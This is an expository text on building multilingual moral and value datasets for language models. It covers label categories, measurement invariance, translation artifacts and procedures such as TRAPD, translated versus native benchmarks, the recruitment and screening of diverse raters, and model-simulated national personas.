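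Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) came across this distinction in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, a study of how language models judge dilemmas in English and Chinese. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Five models scored each story on six moral foundations. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how each score affected the chance that a model would blame the narrator. The results for authority differed unexpectedly between the two collections. When the researchers read the stories, they found that authority mostly meant parents, siblings and in-laws on Reddit, and workplaces and civic rules in the Chinese collection.

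They therefore had a model sort the stories by context and split the authority score into family authority and institutional authority. A story about parents kept its score for family authority and got zero for institutional authority, while a mixed story kept its score for both. The split reduced the difference between the collections and slightly improved the prediction of verdicts. AUC is the chance that the regression gives a higher score to a randomly chosen narrator whom the model blamed than to a randomly chosen one it excused, and random guessing would get 0.5. It rose from 0.764 to 0.768 in English and from 0.778 to 0.782 in Chinese.

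This is weak evidence that models treat the two kinds of authority differently. Most of the family conflicts came from Reddit and most of the institutional ones from the Chinese collection, so any other difference between the sources could produce the same result. A better test would take family and workplace dilemmas from both sources.

Using one label is risky whether or not this result holds. Suppose that 30% of the texts in each of two languages are about authority. In one language, 25% of texts are about parents and 5% about employers, and in the other the proportions are reversed. With a single label, the two languages look identical.

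*Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* used a fixed set of categories. Three models sorted 239 World Values Survey questions, assigning each to a moral foundation or to none. The researchers kept the 88 questions for which at least two models chose the same foundation. They then computed country scores for each foundation and compared them with averages from the newer Moral Foundations Questionnaire in the 15 countries that both surveys cover. For loyalty, authority and purity, the two sources ranked countries similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.84. The correlations for the other foundations were weak or negative, so the researchers dropped those foundations.

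In a separate check, human annotators had largely agreed with the models' choices. Agreement between annotators is therefore not enough to validate a category, because they can evidently agree on where a question belongs even if people's answers to it do not follow the pattern the category predicts.

A vote on a fixed list also cannot add a category that is missing from it. The World Values Survey asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. A model could reasonably assign this question to care, authority, loyalty or no category, but none of these choices would produce a score for filial piety. The authority score passed the check, but it may still combine attitudes to parents with attitudes to the state, because the averages for both could be high in the same countries.

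### Building a labelling scheme

Using one fixed list for all languages takes the least work and keeps the results compatible with earlier datasets. Its designers can at least find out where it fits badly by adding an "other" option and asking annotators to explain each use. If Mongolian annotators choose "other" for 20% of texts and English annotators for 5%, the list probably suits Mongolian less well, though the Mongolian texts may simply be harder to label.

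A team can also keep the shared list and add local categories, such as *qeirat* for Persian. Annotators should then assign the local label in addition to a shared one, not instead of it. Suppose 20% of Persian texts would get the label "loyalty", but annotators mark half of these as *qeirat* instead. Loyalty falls to 10% in Persian and stays the same in every other language, although the texts have not changed. Annotators in other languages should be able to use the new label too, since guarding one's relatives may not be peculiar to Iran. Where a shared category may be too broad, labeling its parts separately is safer. Researchers can combine family and institutional authority later, but they would have to reread the texts to split a single authority label.

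The most demanding option is to build a list in each culture independently and link the lists afterwards. Local researchers collect terms by free listing, as Berniūnas did, and write their own definitions. Bilingual annotators then apply both lists to the same texts. If nearly all the texts given a label from one list also get one particular label from the other, the two labels can count as equivalent. If texts labeled "respect" on the Mongolian list are split among authority, purity and conformity on the English one, the concept has no equivalent on the English list. This option comes closest to Berry's procedure, but it relies on bilinguals, who may not use either list as monolingual speakers would. The intermediate answers from Hong Kong are a reason to worry about this.

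For most multilingual datasets, a shared list with local additions is probably the best compromise. It allows the same comparisons as a fixed list, and the local additions show where those comparisons leave something out.

### Different items for each culture

Boehnke (2026), in *Measurement Invariance*, proposes a more radical change to how questionnaires are built. Researchers usually translate the items, test them for invariance and drop those that fail. More inclusive projects collect items from several cultures, but still translate them into a common language and discard those that do not translate. Both methods tend to remove whatever is most specific to a culture.

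Under Boehnke's proposal, researchers from the different cultures first agree that some construct can be measured in all of them. Each team then writes its own items and collects data without translating anything. The researchers run a factor analysis in each culture and rank the items by how strongly they load on the main factor. They then merge the datasets by matching items with the same rank, even if they have nothing else in common, and test for invariance.

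In an announcement about an earlier essay, Constructor University (2023), where Boehnke teaches, gives an example of why this might be useful. Fathers show warmth very differently in Scandinavia and in Zimbabwe, so a questionnaire based on Western habits may make an African father look less affectionate than he is. Under the new proposal, a Scandinavian item about hugs might correspond to a Zimbabwean item about a father who goes without things to pay school fees.

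The two questionnaires may measure different things even if they pass the test. They would pass just as easily if the Zimbabwean team had written items about enthusiasm for football with similar loadings. Ranking the items also makes a pass more likely, because it pairs strong items with strong ones and weak items with weak ones.

One reply is that identical wording does not guarantee identical meaning either. *Bu daode* is the right translation of "immoral", but people use the two terms for different acts. Boehnke's proposal connects the two questionnaires through the researchers' agreement about the construct, which would rule out the items about football. The teams could also check whether warmth is related to other things in the same way, for example whether children of warm fathers are less anxious in both places. But *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*,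 which concerns a different dispute, points out that such checks already assume comparable scores. If the relation differed, researchers could not tell whether the items were at fault or warmth mattered less in one of the countries.

The reply is reasonable for comparisons of structure and associations, but it does not help with averages. Boehnke asks for invariance of the covariance matrix, which records how the items vary together. In a model with one factor and independent errors, the covariance of any two items is

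covariance = loading of one item × loading of the other × variance of the latent variable

This formula does not include intercepts, so the test does not check them. If Scandinavian children give their hugging item an average of 4.2 and Zimbabwean children give the school-fees item 3.6, the Scandinavian fathers may be warmer, or going without things to pay school fees may demand more of a father than a hug does. The question about African fathers is about averages, so the proposal alone is not enough to answer it. To compare averages, researchers would also need some items that work the same way in both cultures, and these will usually be translations.

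## Translating scenarios, questionnaires and label definitions

A translation can be accurate and fluent and still change people's answers. Take again the man who finds out that his brother steals from work and reports him to the police. A Chinese translator usually has to decide which brother is older, because the everyday words are *gēge* for an elder brother and *dìdi* for a younger one. The translator then has to pick a verb for "reports" and a word for "betrayal". Two competent translators might produce these versions:

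| English | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| his brother | *dìdi*, younger brother | *gēge*, elder brother |
| reports him | *jǔbào*, to report wrongdoing | *gàofā*, to inform against someone |
| a betrayal | *bèipàn*, also used of traitors | *chūmài*, to sell someone out |

To see how far the ratings could move, write a rater's log-odds of saying yes (the logarithm of the chance of yes divided by the chance of no) as

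log-odds = loading × concern for loyalty − threshold

If we set an average rater's concern for loyalty to zero, only the threshold affects the answer. If this rater has a 70% chance of calling the English story a betrayal, the English threshold is −0.85. Suppose that in Version A the younger brother raises the threshold by 0.3, because an elder brother may discipline a younger one, while the neutral verb raises it by 0.2 and the heavy word for betrayal by 0.35. The threshold is then 0, and the chance of a yes is 50%. In Version B, suppose the elder brother lowers the English threshold by 0.3 and the harsher verb lowers it by 0.2, while *chūmài* is about as strong as "betrayal". The threshold is then −1.35, and the chance of a yes is 79%.

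These shifts are invented, but none is large. A shift of 0.3 changes a 50% chance to 57%. Together, the shifts produce a 29-point gap between people who speak the same language, care equally about loyalty and have read a correct translation.

### Kinds of translation artifact

The simplest translation artifact is a moral word that becomes too strong or too weak. In *HISTOIRESMORALES*, Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 translate English moral stories into French. In one story, an employee helps John, "who then tells him to get lost". The model first translated this as *partir*, "to leave", which makes John much less rude, although his rudeness is the point of the story. The corrected version uses *dégager*.

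Translators may also have to settle something that the original leaves open, as with the brother's age. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) includes a machine-translated dilemma with several faults of this and other kinds. Kevin, a police officer, has to decide whether to arrest his cousin on circumstantial evidence. In the Chinese scenario, the cousin is an older male relative on the father's side, but in the first answer option he is a cousin from another branch of the family. "Guilt" is translated as *zuì'è*, which is closer to "evil". The second option in English is to hold off the arrest and investigate further, but the Chinese leaves out this action and lists only its risks. One risk is that the real criminal will "claim" more victims, and the Chinese verb used for "claim" means to assert something. People checked the dataset's translations by hand, so the annotators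 may have seen a better version.

Grammar can also add information that the original text leaves out. Past-tense verbs in Russian are masculine or feminine, so a story about what "the doctor" did usually reveals the doctor's sex. Korean and Japanese dialogue has to be written at a particular level of politeness. A son who tells his father "you're wrong" in English could be calm or insolent, but a Korean translator has to choose one, and raters who care about authority will react to the choice.

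Unfamiliar institutions can change how readers judge a scenario even when the translation is accurate. In one of the classic dilemmas behind Kumar and Jurgens's dataset, Heinz cannot afford a cancer drug for his dying wife and considers stealing it. Readers in a country where public insurance pays for such drugs may wonder why he does not go to a hospital, and may judge the theft more harshly.

Answer scales need as much care as the scenarios. Suppose the middle of a five-point scale is "somewhat wrong". A German translator could write *etwas falsch*, "a little wrong", or *ziemlich falsch*, "fairly wrong". With *ziemlich*, people who mildly disapprove will tend to answer one step lower on every item.

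Clumsy machine translation can also affect raters by making the characters seem less real or the task less serious. If the English version is the original and every other version is machine-translated, English-speaking raters also differ from the other raters in how natural their text sounds.

A badly translated label definition affects every use of the label, so it is as hard to detect from the ratings as a faulty answer scale. The label "care", for example, could easily be mistranslated. French philosophers often keep the English word, as in *éthique du care*, because the obvious French words are either too medical or too tender. An annotator whose definition uses one of those French words will apply the label to different texts than an annotator working from the English definition.

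In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of 37 moral theories, value systems and reasoning strategies and asked them to select the relevant ones for each dilemma. They used Google Translate to put the descriptions into five other languages. For one situation, the selection included first-principles reasoning in English and contractarianism (the view that right actions are those people could agree to under fair conditions) in Korean. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to Western rationalism and Confucian values, but it could also arise if translation made a description sound more apt in Korean.

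### Producing and checking a translation

The standard reference is the International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017). Only five of its 18 guidelines are about developing the translated test. Three are about conditions to meet beforehand, four are about confirming with data that the versions are equivalent, and the rest are about administration, scoring and documentation.

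Work on a translation should begin before the original is final. In a translatability review, translators mark whatever in a draft will be hard to translate, so that the designers can still change it. Some languages have separate words for older and younger brothers, for example, so translators would mark "his brother", and the designers could make him a younger brother in every language. The European Social Survey does this by having translators produce draft translations, as Dorer (2011) describes in *Advance translation in the 5th round of the European Social Survey (ESS)*. *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (Dorer, 2022) reports that teams in Switzerland and Italy translated the eleventh-round draft into Italian, and others made lighter versions in German and Polish. Survey designers also attach notes to difficult terms. A note on "betrayal" might explain that it means letting down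 someone who trusted you and does not imply treason.

The translation then follows a procedure called TRAPD, for translation, review, adjudication, pre-testing and documentation. At least two translators work independently on the same text. They should translate into their mother tongue and live in the country where people will answer the questions, and one of them should be a trained professional. They then go through the drafts item by item with a reviewer who knows both languages and how questionnaires work. An adjudicator settles any remaining disagreements and approves the result. Countries that share a language with another participating country may instead split the questionnaire between translators, who take alternate blocks of four or five questions so that no one's habits affect a whole topic.

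Disagreement between the translators is the most useful result of this procedure. If one writes *dìdi* (younger brother) and the other *gēge* (older brother), the team learns that the English doesn't specify which is meant. A translator working alone would probably choose one without noticing. Dorer adds that survey questions often need spoken rather than written wording, which a group is more likely to notice.

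*Documenting Survey Translation* (Behr, 2020) is about recording the translation process. Analysts may find an odd item years later and need to know whether the translators had doubts about it. The record also helps when a survey runs in waves. According to *The TRAPD method for survey translation*, from the European Values Study, the study's translations have to be comparable across countries, with earlier waves, and with the World Values Survey. Correcting an old translation mistake can therefore create an apparent change in values.

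Many researchers use back-translation instead. A second translator translates the text back into the original language, and the researchers compare the result with the original. This catches omissions, such as the missing action in Kevin's dilemma, and researchers who cannot read the target language can do it. But both Chinese versions of the brothers' story would probably come back as "reports his brother to the police", because English does not require the distinctions that make them different. A skilled back-translator may also repair a clumsy translation, which hides its faults. The comparison also tends to favor word-for-word translations over good idiomatic ones, which come back looking different from the original. Dorer considers the team approach better than back-translation and no more expensive or complicated.

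A team that is satisfied with its text can use cognitive interviews to check how other people read it. Respondents answer a question, then explain what they took it to mean and how they arrived at the answer. For the brothers' story, an interviewer might ask what else would count as *bèipàn*. If people mention only spies and unfaithful husbands, the word is too narrow. Designers of the European Social Survey's eleventh round held such interviews in German, Hungarian and English while they were still drafting the source questionnaire. The survey's *Translation Assessment* page describes two further checks for finished translations. An outside firm verifies the language and meaning, and the national teams look for formal differences from the source, with guidance from researchers at a Spanish university.

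Interviews show how a question can go wrong but not by how much. To measure that, researchers can recruit bilinguals and randomly assign each of them one language version. Because assignment is random, the two groups should care equally about loyalty on average, so a difference in their answers must come from the language version or from sampling error. With 100 people per version, and answers of around 50–70% yes, the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That sample is large enough to detect a 20-point gap, but a 10-point gap would take about 400 people per version. If there are many scenarios, each person can read half in each language, with the halves swapped for the other group. This lets researchers separate a person's general strictness from the effect of the wording.

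The same design works for label definitions. The texts stay in one language, and researchers randomly assign the language in which each annotator reads the definitions. The main weakness is that the participants are bilingual. They may translate in their heads, or know that the English word translated as *bèipàn* is broader, and so miss a problem that would mislead people who speak only Chinese. A difference between the versions is therefore good evidence that the language matters, but finding no difference is weaker evidence that the translation is sound.

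### How four moral datasets were made

Few datasets for language models have gone through all these steps. Four widely different approaches are worth comparing.

| Dataset | Original text | Translation | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniMoral | English dilemmas | By machine, checked by hand | Speakers of six languages who read the translations |
| ValueEval'24, English release | News and manifestos in nine languages | By machine | Annotators who read the originals |
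| Histoires Morales | English stories | By GPT-3.5, with corrected examples | The English dataset; French speakers checked a sample |
| MCLASH | English dilemmas | Adapted by a model, revised by native speakers | Descriptions of a character's priorities |

Kumar and Jurgens's UniMoral dataset contains 488 dilemmas. A Llama model wrote 288 of them as variations on 16 cases from psychological tests, and a model rephrased the other 200 from Reddit posts. SeamlessM4T, a translation model, then translated the dilemmas from English into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Three people judged each dilemma in each language, and all the judges also filled in questionnaires about their moral and cultural values.

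The labels therefore come from speakers of each language, but the dilemmas are translated. Kumar and Jurgens report that Chinese speakers gave more weight to politeness and Spanish speakers to the good of the majority, and suggest that differences in moral philosophy may be the cause. The translated wording could also be the cause, and the dataset cannot rule this out because each group read only its own version. Wording could likewise explain why models predict people's choices better in some of the six languages than in others.

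In ValueEval'24, by contrast, annotators labelled news articles and political manifestos in the original languages, but many researchers train and test models on the English release. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* reports that Turkish (15.0%) and Dutch (14.8%) each account for more of the sentences than English (13.9%). A label may therefore reflect a nuance that is missing from the English translation.

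The study also tested whether translation makes values harder for a model to detect. It used the macro-F1 score, which combines missed labels and false alarms for each value and then averages over the values. When the researchers matched translated sentences and English originals on the number of values per sentence, the model scored between 0.001 and 0.032 lower on the translated ones across three training runs, about as much as the scores varied between runs. Before matching, the model scored higher on translated sentences (0.320) than on English originals (0.254), but 54.4% of the translated sentences carry a value, compared with only 28.3% of the originals, and rare labels are harder to detect.

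This is reassuring for people who build classifiers. It is weaker evidence about whether the English sentences express the same values as the originals, and nobody has audited the quality of the translations. The texts come from different outlets and cover different topics, and the English annotators may have needed stronger evidence before marking a value, so the gap between 28.3% and 54.4% doesn't show that English-language politics is less concerned with values.

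For Histoires Morales, Leteno and colleagues translated 12,000 short stories into French, each with a norm, a situation, a moral action and an immoral one. They improved the translation prompt in stages. A plain request to translate left the name John and a tip in dollars unchanged. They then asked for the stories to be adapted to French culture, and finally added 15 faulty translations with human explanations of the errors. Annotators compared translations from the last two prompts on 100 stories and preferred those made with the examples in 80% of cases.

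They also asked four French annotators whether 500 of the norms, with the accompanying actions, held in France. An entry passed if no more than one annotator objected, and 98% of the norms passed. Most datasets have no check this direct, although the project's annotators were mostly computer science students. It shows that French people accept the norms, but not that they consider breaking them as serious as Americans do. For example, the translation changed John's dollar tip to a euro, but French customers are under less pressure to tip, so the same action may seem merely polite in the United States and generous in France.

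Lee and colleagues went further with MCLASH, the dataset they built for *MET*. They used a model, Qwen3-32B, to rewrite 345 long English dilemmas for Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish readers while preserving the values in conflict. Native speakers then revised the results with a checklist covering food, holidays, institutions, gestures, idioms and units. For example, Amazon might become Naver or Kakao in Korean. Finally, the researchers translated the stories back into English to look for remaining American names, which is a sensible use of back-translation. They do not report how often revisers agreed because, they argue, many different replacements can be equally good.

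### Is an adapted scenario still the same item?

Replacing Amazon with Naver probably changes little. But in one of the examples that Lee and colleagues gave their revisers, a story proposing an alert system for racism against Black people could become one proposing an alert system for discrimination against ethnic minorities. The two stories involve the same values, but they differ in the history behind them, the laws that apply and how serious readers think the problem is. If fewer Koreans than Americans approved of the alert system, the reason could be their values or that they read a milder story.

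This matters less for MCLASH, where the model has to decide as a described character would. The description determines whether the right answer is yes, no or ambiguous, so a story can change a good deal without changing that answer. When researchers want to compare what people in two countries think of the action, the same changes can distort the comparison.

Researchers can at least test the adaptation by randomly assigning Korean readers to a direct translation or the adapted version. If the two groups' ratings agree, the adaptation has not changed the item much for Koreans. If they differ, researchers still have to find out whether the direct translation was confusing or the adapted story was milder, for example by asking readers how familiar the situation seems and how much harm it involves. Until then, it is safer to treat the adapted story as a new item and to compare averages using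 scenarios that needed little adaptation.

Adaptation also changes the set of items. Lee and colleagues dropped dilemmas that seemed irrelevant to a culture or that the model had adapted badly, leaving 330 in Malay but only 264 in Chinese. A fair comparison should use only the dilemmas that remain in all the languages compared, which are likely to be the least culturally specific. Lee and colleagues also define each culture as all the regions where people speak the language. If a Spanish version uses a Mexican company, court and currency, these will be foreign to readers in Spain.

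### Translated and native benchmarks compared

If adaptation is risky and direct translation brings in foreign content, researchers could write new items in each language instead. The best recent evidence on how much difference this makes comes from tests of knowledge. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 language models' results on DeepL translations of MMLU, a large English multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, with their results on tests originally written in Estonian, Lithuanian, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

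They first measured how similarly the two tests rank the models, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Strong models do well on almost any test, though, so similar rankings could reflect general ability. The researchers therefore predicted each native score from the model's size and its reading comprehension in the language, then measured how much more variance adding the translated MMLU score explained. They called the evidence robust if the improvement was statistically significant and held up both when they resampled the models and when they removed any one model family.

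| Native test | Tau | Extra variance explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 12.8% | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4% | Robust |
| Lithuanian exam questions (INCLUDE) | 0.87 | 7.6% | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4.1% | Robust |
| Danish citizenship tests | 0.82 | 0.9% | Marginal |
| Estonian exam questions (INCLUDE) | 0.72 | 5.9% | Marginal |
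| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5% | None (p = 0.242) |

A tau of 0.89 means that the two tests rank about 94% of model pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.51 means about 76%. Translated MMLU works best as a substitute for native exams that cover similar subjects, and worst for facts about Swedish people and events. The Norwegian quiz gave a robust result even though it is largely about Norwegian culture, so local content is not always a problem. The Swedish facts test is also the only one with open-ended answers, so its format may partly explain its weaker result.

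Thellmann and colleagues caution that even a robust result does not prove that the two tests measure the same thing. It also does not make a model's score on the Swedish translation comparable with its score on a native Swedish test, since one test may be much harder than the other.

The results are only suggestive for moral scenarios, because value questions have no answer key and the study covered a small part of Europe. Still, they give a reason to expect that translated scenarios will work better for theft or broken promises than for obligations specific to one society. Translating a collection that has no dilemma about *qeirat* will not add one.

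### What similarity scores miss

Teams with thousands of translated sentences often check them automatically. One method converts the original and the translation into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measures how close they are. Related tools predict translation quality directly. These scores can expose gross errors like a missing clause, but people may still judge the two texts differently even when the score is high.

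Changing one word may change a text's moral rating but have little effect on its embedding, which reflects everything in the sentence. Versions A and B of the brothers' story share the theft, the family tie, the police and the question at the end. Any reasonable similarity measure should place them close to each other and to the English, although the ratings of A and B differ by 29 points in the example. Training does not correct for this, because developers generally train embedding models to recognise texts with similar content, without data on how strongly readers condemn the events described.

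Histoires Morales shows that good translations can also score too low. Leteno and colleagues used a quality score from 0 to 1, and each type of sentence averaged above 0.83. When they inspected the translations that scored below 0.7, they found nothing that needed correcting. Many contained good French idioms, such as *poser un lapin* (literally "to put down a rabbit") for standing somebody up. Automatically replacing low-scoring translations would therefore have removed good translations.

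Researchers can use the bilingual trial to test whether a similarity score is useful for moral texts. For each scenario, they can calculate how much the ratings differed between the two versions, then check whether the differences were larger for scenarios with lower similarity scores. If so, they can use the score to help decide which of the remaining translations people should read first.

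## Recruiting raters beyond WEIRD samples

Even with a perfect translation, researchers learn only about the people who read it, and in psychology these have mostly been Westerners, many of them students. In 2010 the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan named such populations WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They cited an analysis of leading journals in which 96% of samples came from countries with 12% of the world's population. After comparing results on perception, fairness and reasoning across societies, they concluded that WEIRD people are often outliers and so a poor basis for claims about people in general.

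Jesse Graham and colleagues introduced the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 2011 with data from a largely WEIRD population, visitors to YourMorals.org, a website where people go to learn about their own morals. In the main sample, 80% were American and 87% were White, and the average participant had finished college. The wider data included every major region of the world, but about 95% of it came from Western democracies. This may help explain why the questionnaire's five-factor structure fit poorly when other researchers tested it in 27 countries.

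### What a narrow pool does to labels

The developers' sample first affects the categories, because developers keep the items and labels that work in that sample and rarely think of the ones that would matter elsewhere. If Buchtel and colleagues had asked only the Canadians and Australians to list immoral acts, for example, killing would have been prominent and spitting in the street would hardly have appeared.

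When most raters come from one culture, their answers also largely determine the majority label. Suppose 80 raters from culture A and 20 from culture B read about the man who reports his brother to the police, and 30% of the A raters and 80% of the B raters call it a betrayal. There are then 24 + 16 = 40 votes out of 100 for betrayal, so the dataset records "not a betrayal". Even if all 20 B raters had said yes, the total would have been only 44. With this mix, the B raters can change the label only when between 37.5% and 62.5% of the A raters say yes.

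Most datasets use only a few raters per text, so the label depends partly on chance. Suppose each text goes to five people drawn at random from a large pool with the same 80:20 mix. A text like this one then gets the label "betrayal" 32% of the time, compared with 16% if all five raters come from A and 94% if all five come from B. About a third of the panels include nobody from B.

The same pool then certifies the classifiers trained on its labels. Suppose the majority labels of A and B agree on 75% of texts, and a classifier matches A's labels 90% of the time. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the cultural disagreements, it matches B's labels

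0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70

of the time. The second term covers texts where the classifier gets A's label wrong and so happens to give B's. If A's raters also decide the labels in the test set, the developers will report 90% accuracy and never see the 70%.

### Annotators from many countries

Three earlier projects measured how much the choice of raters matters: *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023); *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the CREHate dataset; and *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024). All three used English texts.

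| Project | Raters | Task | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santy and colleagues | 1,096 volunteers, 87 countries | Rate the acceptability of 300 actions, or mark hate speech in 300 texts | For acceptability, correlation with the original labels from 0.76 (English-speaking countries) to 0.45 (Latin America) |
| Lee and colleagues | 1,061 paid annotators, five English-speaking countries | Mark 1,580 posts as hateful or not | Two countries' labels agree on 78.8% of posts on average; two random groups agree on 81% |
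| Davani and colleagues | 4,309 panel members, 21 countries | Rate the offensiveness of 4,554 comments | Reliability of 0.09–0.14 within regions and 0.09–0.11 across them |

The gap in the first row looks large. The actions that raters judged came from Social Chemistry, a dataset of social norms labelled mostly by White, college-educated American women. Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of an action and correlated the averages with the original labels. The correlation was 0.76 for raters who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.75 for those from Confucian countries, and only 0.54 for those from African and Islamic countries.

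Much of this gap could be due to the number of ratings. English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 ratings, about 28 per action, while Latin America supplied 281, fewer than one per action. Averaging 28 ratings removes most of the individual noise, which raises the correlation. Based on how much the English-speaking raters agreed with one another, a single rating per action from them would correlate with the labels at only about 0.55. That is about the same as the African and Islamic figure and not far above the Latin American one.

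The gap between native speakers of English (0.76) and everyone else (0.62) is harder to explain this way. The non-native speakers supplied about seven ratings per action, which should have given about 0.73 by the same calculation. But this comparison does not separate the effects of culture and skill in English.

CREHate avoids the problem of unequal numbers because five people from each country labelled every post. All five countries' majority labels agreed on only 56.2% of posts. On its own, this figure exaggerates the effect of culture, since any two panels of five will disagree about some posts. The researchers therefore also compared random groups of five drawn from all the annotators. On average, panels from two different countries agreed only about two percentage points less often than the random groups did. The gap was seven points for Singapore and South Africa, the pair that differed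 most.

Singapore stood out in this study, but it was the only country whose annotators came from the platform Tictag. The Americans came from Mechanical Turk and the others from Prolific, so the effects of platform and country are hard to separate. Singaporeans also agreed least with one another, which makes their majority labels noisier.

Still, noise probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the two countries' labels. GPT-4, then a leading model, matched the American labels on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean ones on 74.7%. On posts where all five of a country's raters agreed, the figures were 95.3% and 87.1%. A developer who tested the model only on American labels would have overestimated how well it matched Singaporean ones.

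Davani and colleagues covered far more of the world. They found the most regional disagreement over comments that mention religion, gender or sexual orientation. For example, most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found a comment about transgender athletes offensive, while most in the other four regions did not. A split over a single comment is weak evidence of a regional difference, since a region might have only three raters for it. If 60% of people in a region find a comment offensive, the majority of a panel of three will find it inoffensive 35% of the time. People within the same region also disagreed a lot, as the low reliability within regions shows, partly because the researchers had picked many of the comments for being contentious.

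### More countries, similar people

A rater pool can include 20 countries and still consist largely of one kind of person. Raters for D3CODE had to belong to an online survey panel and report a high level of English. In sub-Saharan Africa, 60% of the raters were 30 or younger and only 10% were over 50, although the researchers had set a minimum of 15% for the older group. Raters from Africa and East Asia were less likely than North Americans to say that they did not understand a comment (2% against 6%). They may have been reluctant to admit it, or the English requirement may have selected unusually confident readers.

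Researchers often recruit students living abroad in place of people in their home countries. A Chinese postgraduate in London reads English every day and has chosen to live in another country, so she may judge the brothers' story more like her British classmates than like her grandparents. Such samples will tend to understate cultural differences. They can also make a questionnaire look more invariant than it is. If it passes an invariance test among English-reading students in 20 countries, the result supports comparisons only among such students.

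*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes Re3Culture, a dataset of value judgments by more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Prolific had only dozens of annotators in China and Singapore, so the team hired local firms to recruit participants. It checked nationality, length of residence, first language, family background and the culture people said they belonged to, and then sampled across age, gender and region or ethnicity. This cost $15 to $28.50 per participant-hour, including the firms' fees. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which probably excluded some older and poorer people.

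On Schwartz's value questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, nearly as large as the difference between cultures (0.354). Small groups have noisier averages, which may inflate the first figure. Even so, a Japanese sample made up only of people in their twenties could give quite a misleading picture of how Japan differs from Korea.

### Screening out bad answers and unusual ones

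Researchers who pay strangers to answer questions online need a way to catch people who click at random. In one study in *Why don't we care more about carelessness?* (2020), nearly a quarter of participants showed signs of careless answering, and excluding them changed the conclusions in unpredictable ways.

One rule for screening out careless answers can remove different shares of people in different countries. Grau, Ebbeler and Banse (2019), in *Cultural Differences in Careless Responding*, studied 8,320 people in 34 countries and found that a country's rate of careless answers was strongly correlated with its human development, individualism and power distance. Carelessness was also related to a person's education, so strict screening may change the educational mix of a sample. Carelessness can also vary with the survey medium. Magraw-Mickelson, Wang and Gollwitzer found that Chinese working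 adults were more careless on a computer than on paper, while German students were more careless on paper than on a smartphone.

Re3Culture's most debatable rule requires participants to fill in the questionnaire again if their answers to a pair of oppositely worded items do not differ in a reasonable direction. The rule makes sense for "I am usually calm" and "I am rarely calm", since someone who strongly agrees with both has probably not read them. But the Schwartz questionnaire has no such direct negations. Its opposing items express values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, and a person may sincerely care about both, as with adventure and safety.

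People may also give similar answers to both items for cultural reasons. The habit of agreeing with statements in general is more common in some populations, as He and van de Vijver reported. Grau and colleagues found that this habit overlaps with careless answering, although the two are statistically distinct. In 1999 Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett argued that Chinese people are readier than Americans to accept both sides of an apparent contradiction, which is a particular concern for a dataset about East Asia. The D3CODE raters who agreed most with all six moral foundations came mainly from South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. A rule against agreeing with everything would affect these regions most, whether the answers reflected conviction or habit.

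Requiring participants to repeat a questionnaire until their answers to opposing values diverge can make a later invariance test too easy to pass. The final data will fit Schwartz's circle better in every country, partly because the researchers required that pattern.

Re3Culture also has rules about the content of written answers. Reviewers reject an account of the culture's values if it is clearly inaccurate or stereotypical, or if only a very small minority would share it, though they accept unusual views held by an identifiable group. They also reject an annotator's work if more than 80% of the personal answers closely resemble the cultural ones. This should catch people who copy and paste, but it also penalises anyone who agrees with their community's norms. Yao and colleagues report that personal and perceived cultural values differ, but this rule may have produced part of the difference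 in the written answers.

Checks on behaviour carry less risk because they don't depend on what someone believes. Re3Culture also includes items that tell participants which answer to choose, limits how many annotations a person may finish in under eight minutes, and flags people who keep ranking values in the order shown on the screen. If researchers also want to use opposing items, they should report the failure rate in each country and run the invariance test both with and without the people who failed. Short interviews with a few of those people would help show whether they misread the items or meant what they said.

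### Simulated national personas

Because recruitment is slow and expensive, some researchers ask a language model to answer as a person from each country. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro play ten national personas and judge whether the values in 500 question-and-answer pairs were appropriate. No two personas agreed on 90% or more of the pairs, and the German and French personas each agreed with the Arab and Russian ones on less than 70%. Chen and colleagues read this as evidence of cultural diversity and used it to motivate their annotation method, although human annotators labelled the benchmark.

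The experiment shows that Gemini answers differently when it plays different nationalities, but not that Germans and Russians disagree in this way, because one model answers for all ten personas. If the model has learned a stereotype of Russians, asking it about more texts will only repeat the stereotype. The agreement rates also need a baseline, such as how often the German persona gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded. Even random groups of people agreed on only 81% of posts in CREHate.

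Yao and colleagues compared simulated participants with real ones. Telling models which culture and demographic group to represent brought their answers closer to people's, but random subsets of real participants still matched the full sample better. The simulated participants varied less than the real ones and resembled adults under 45 more than older adults. In Singapore, they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly all the cultures, their answers were closer to what real participants thought their community expected than to what those participants valued themselves.

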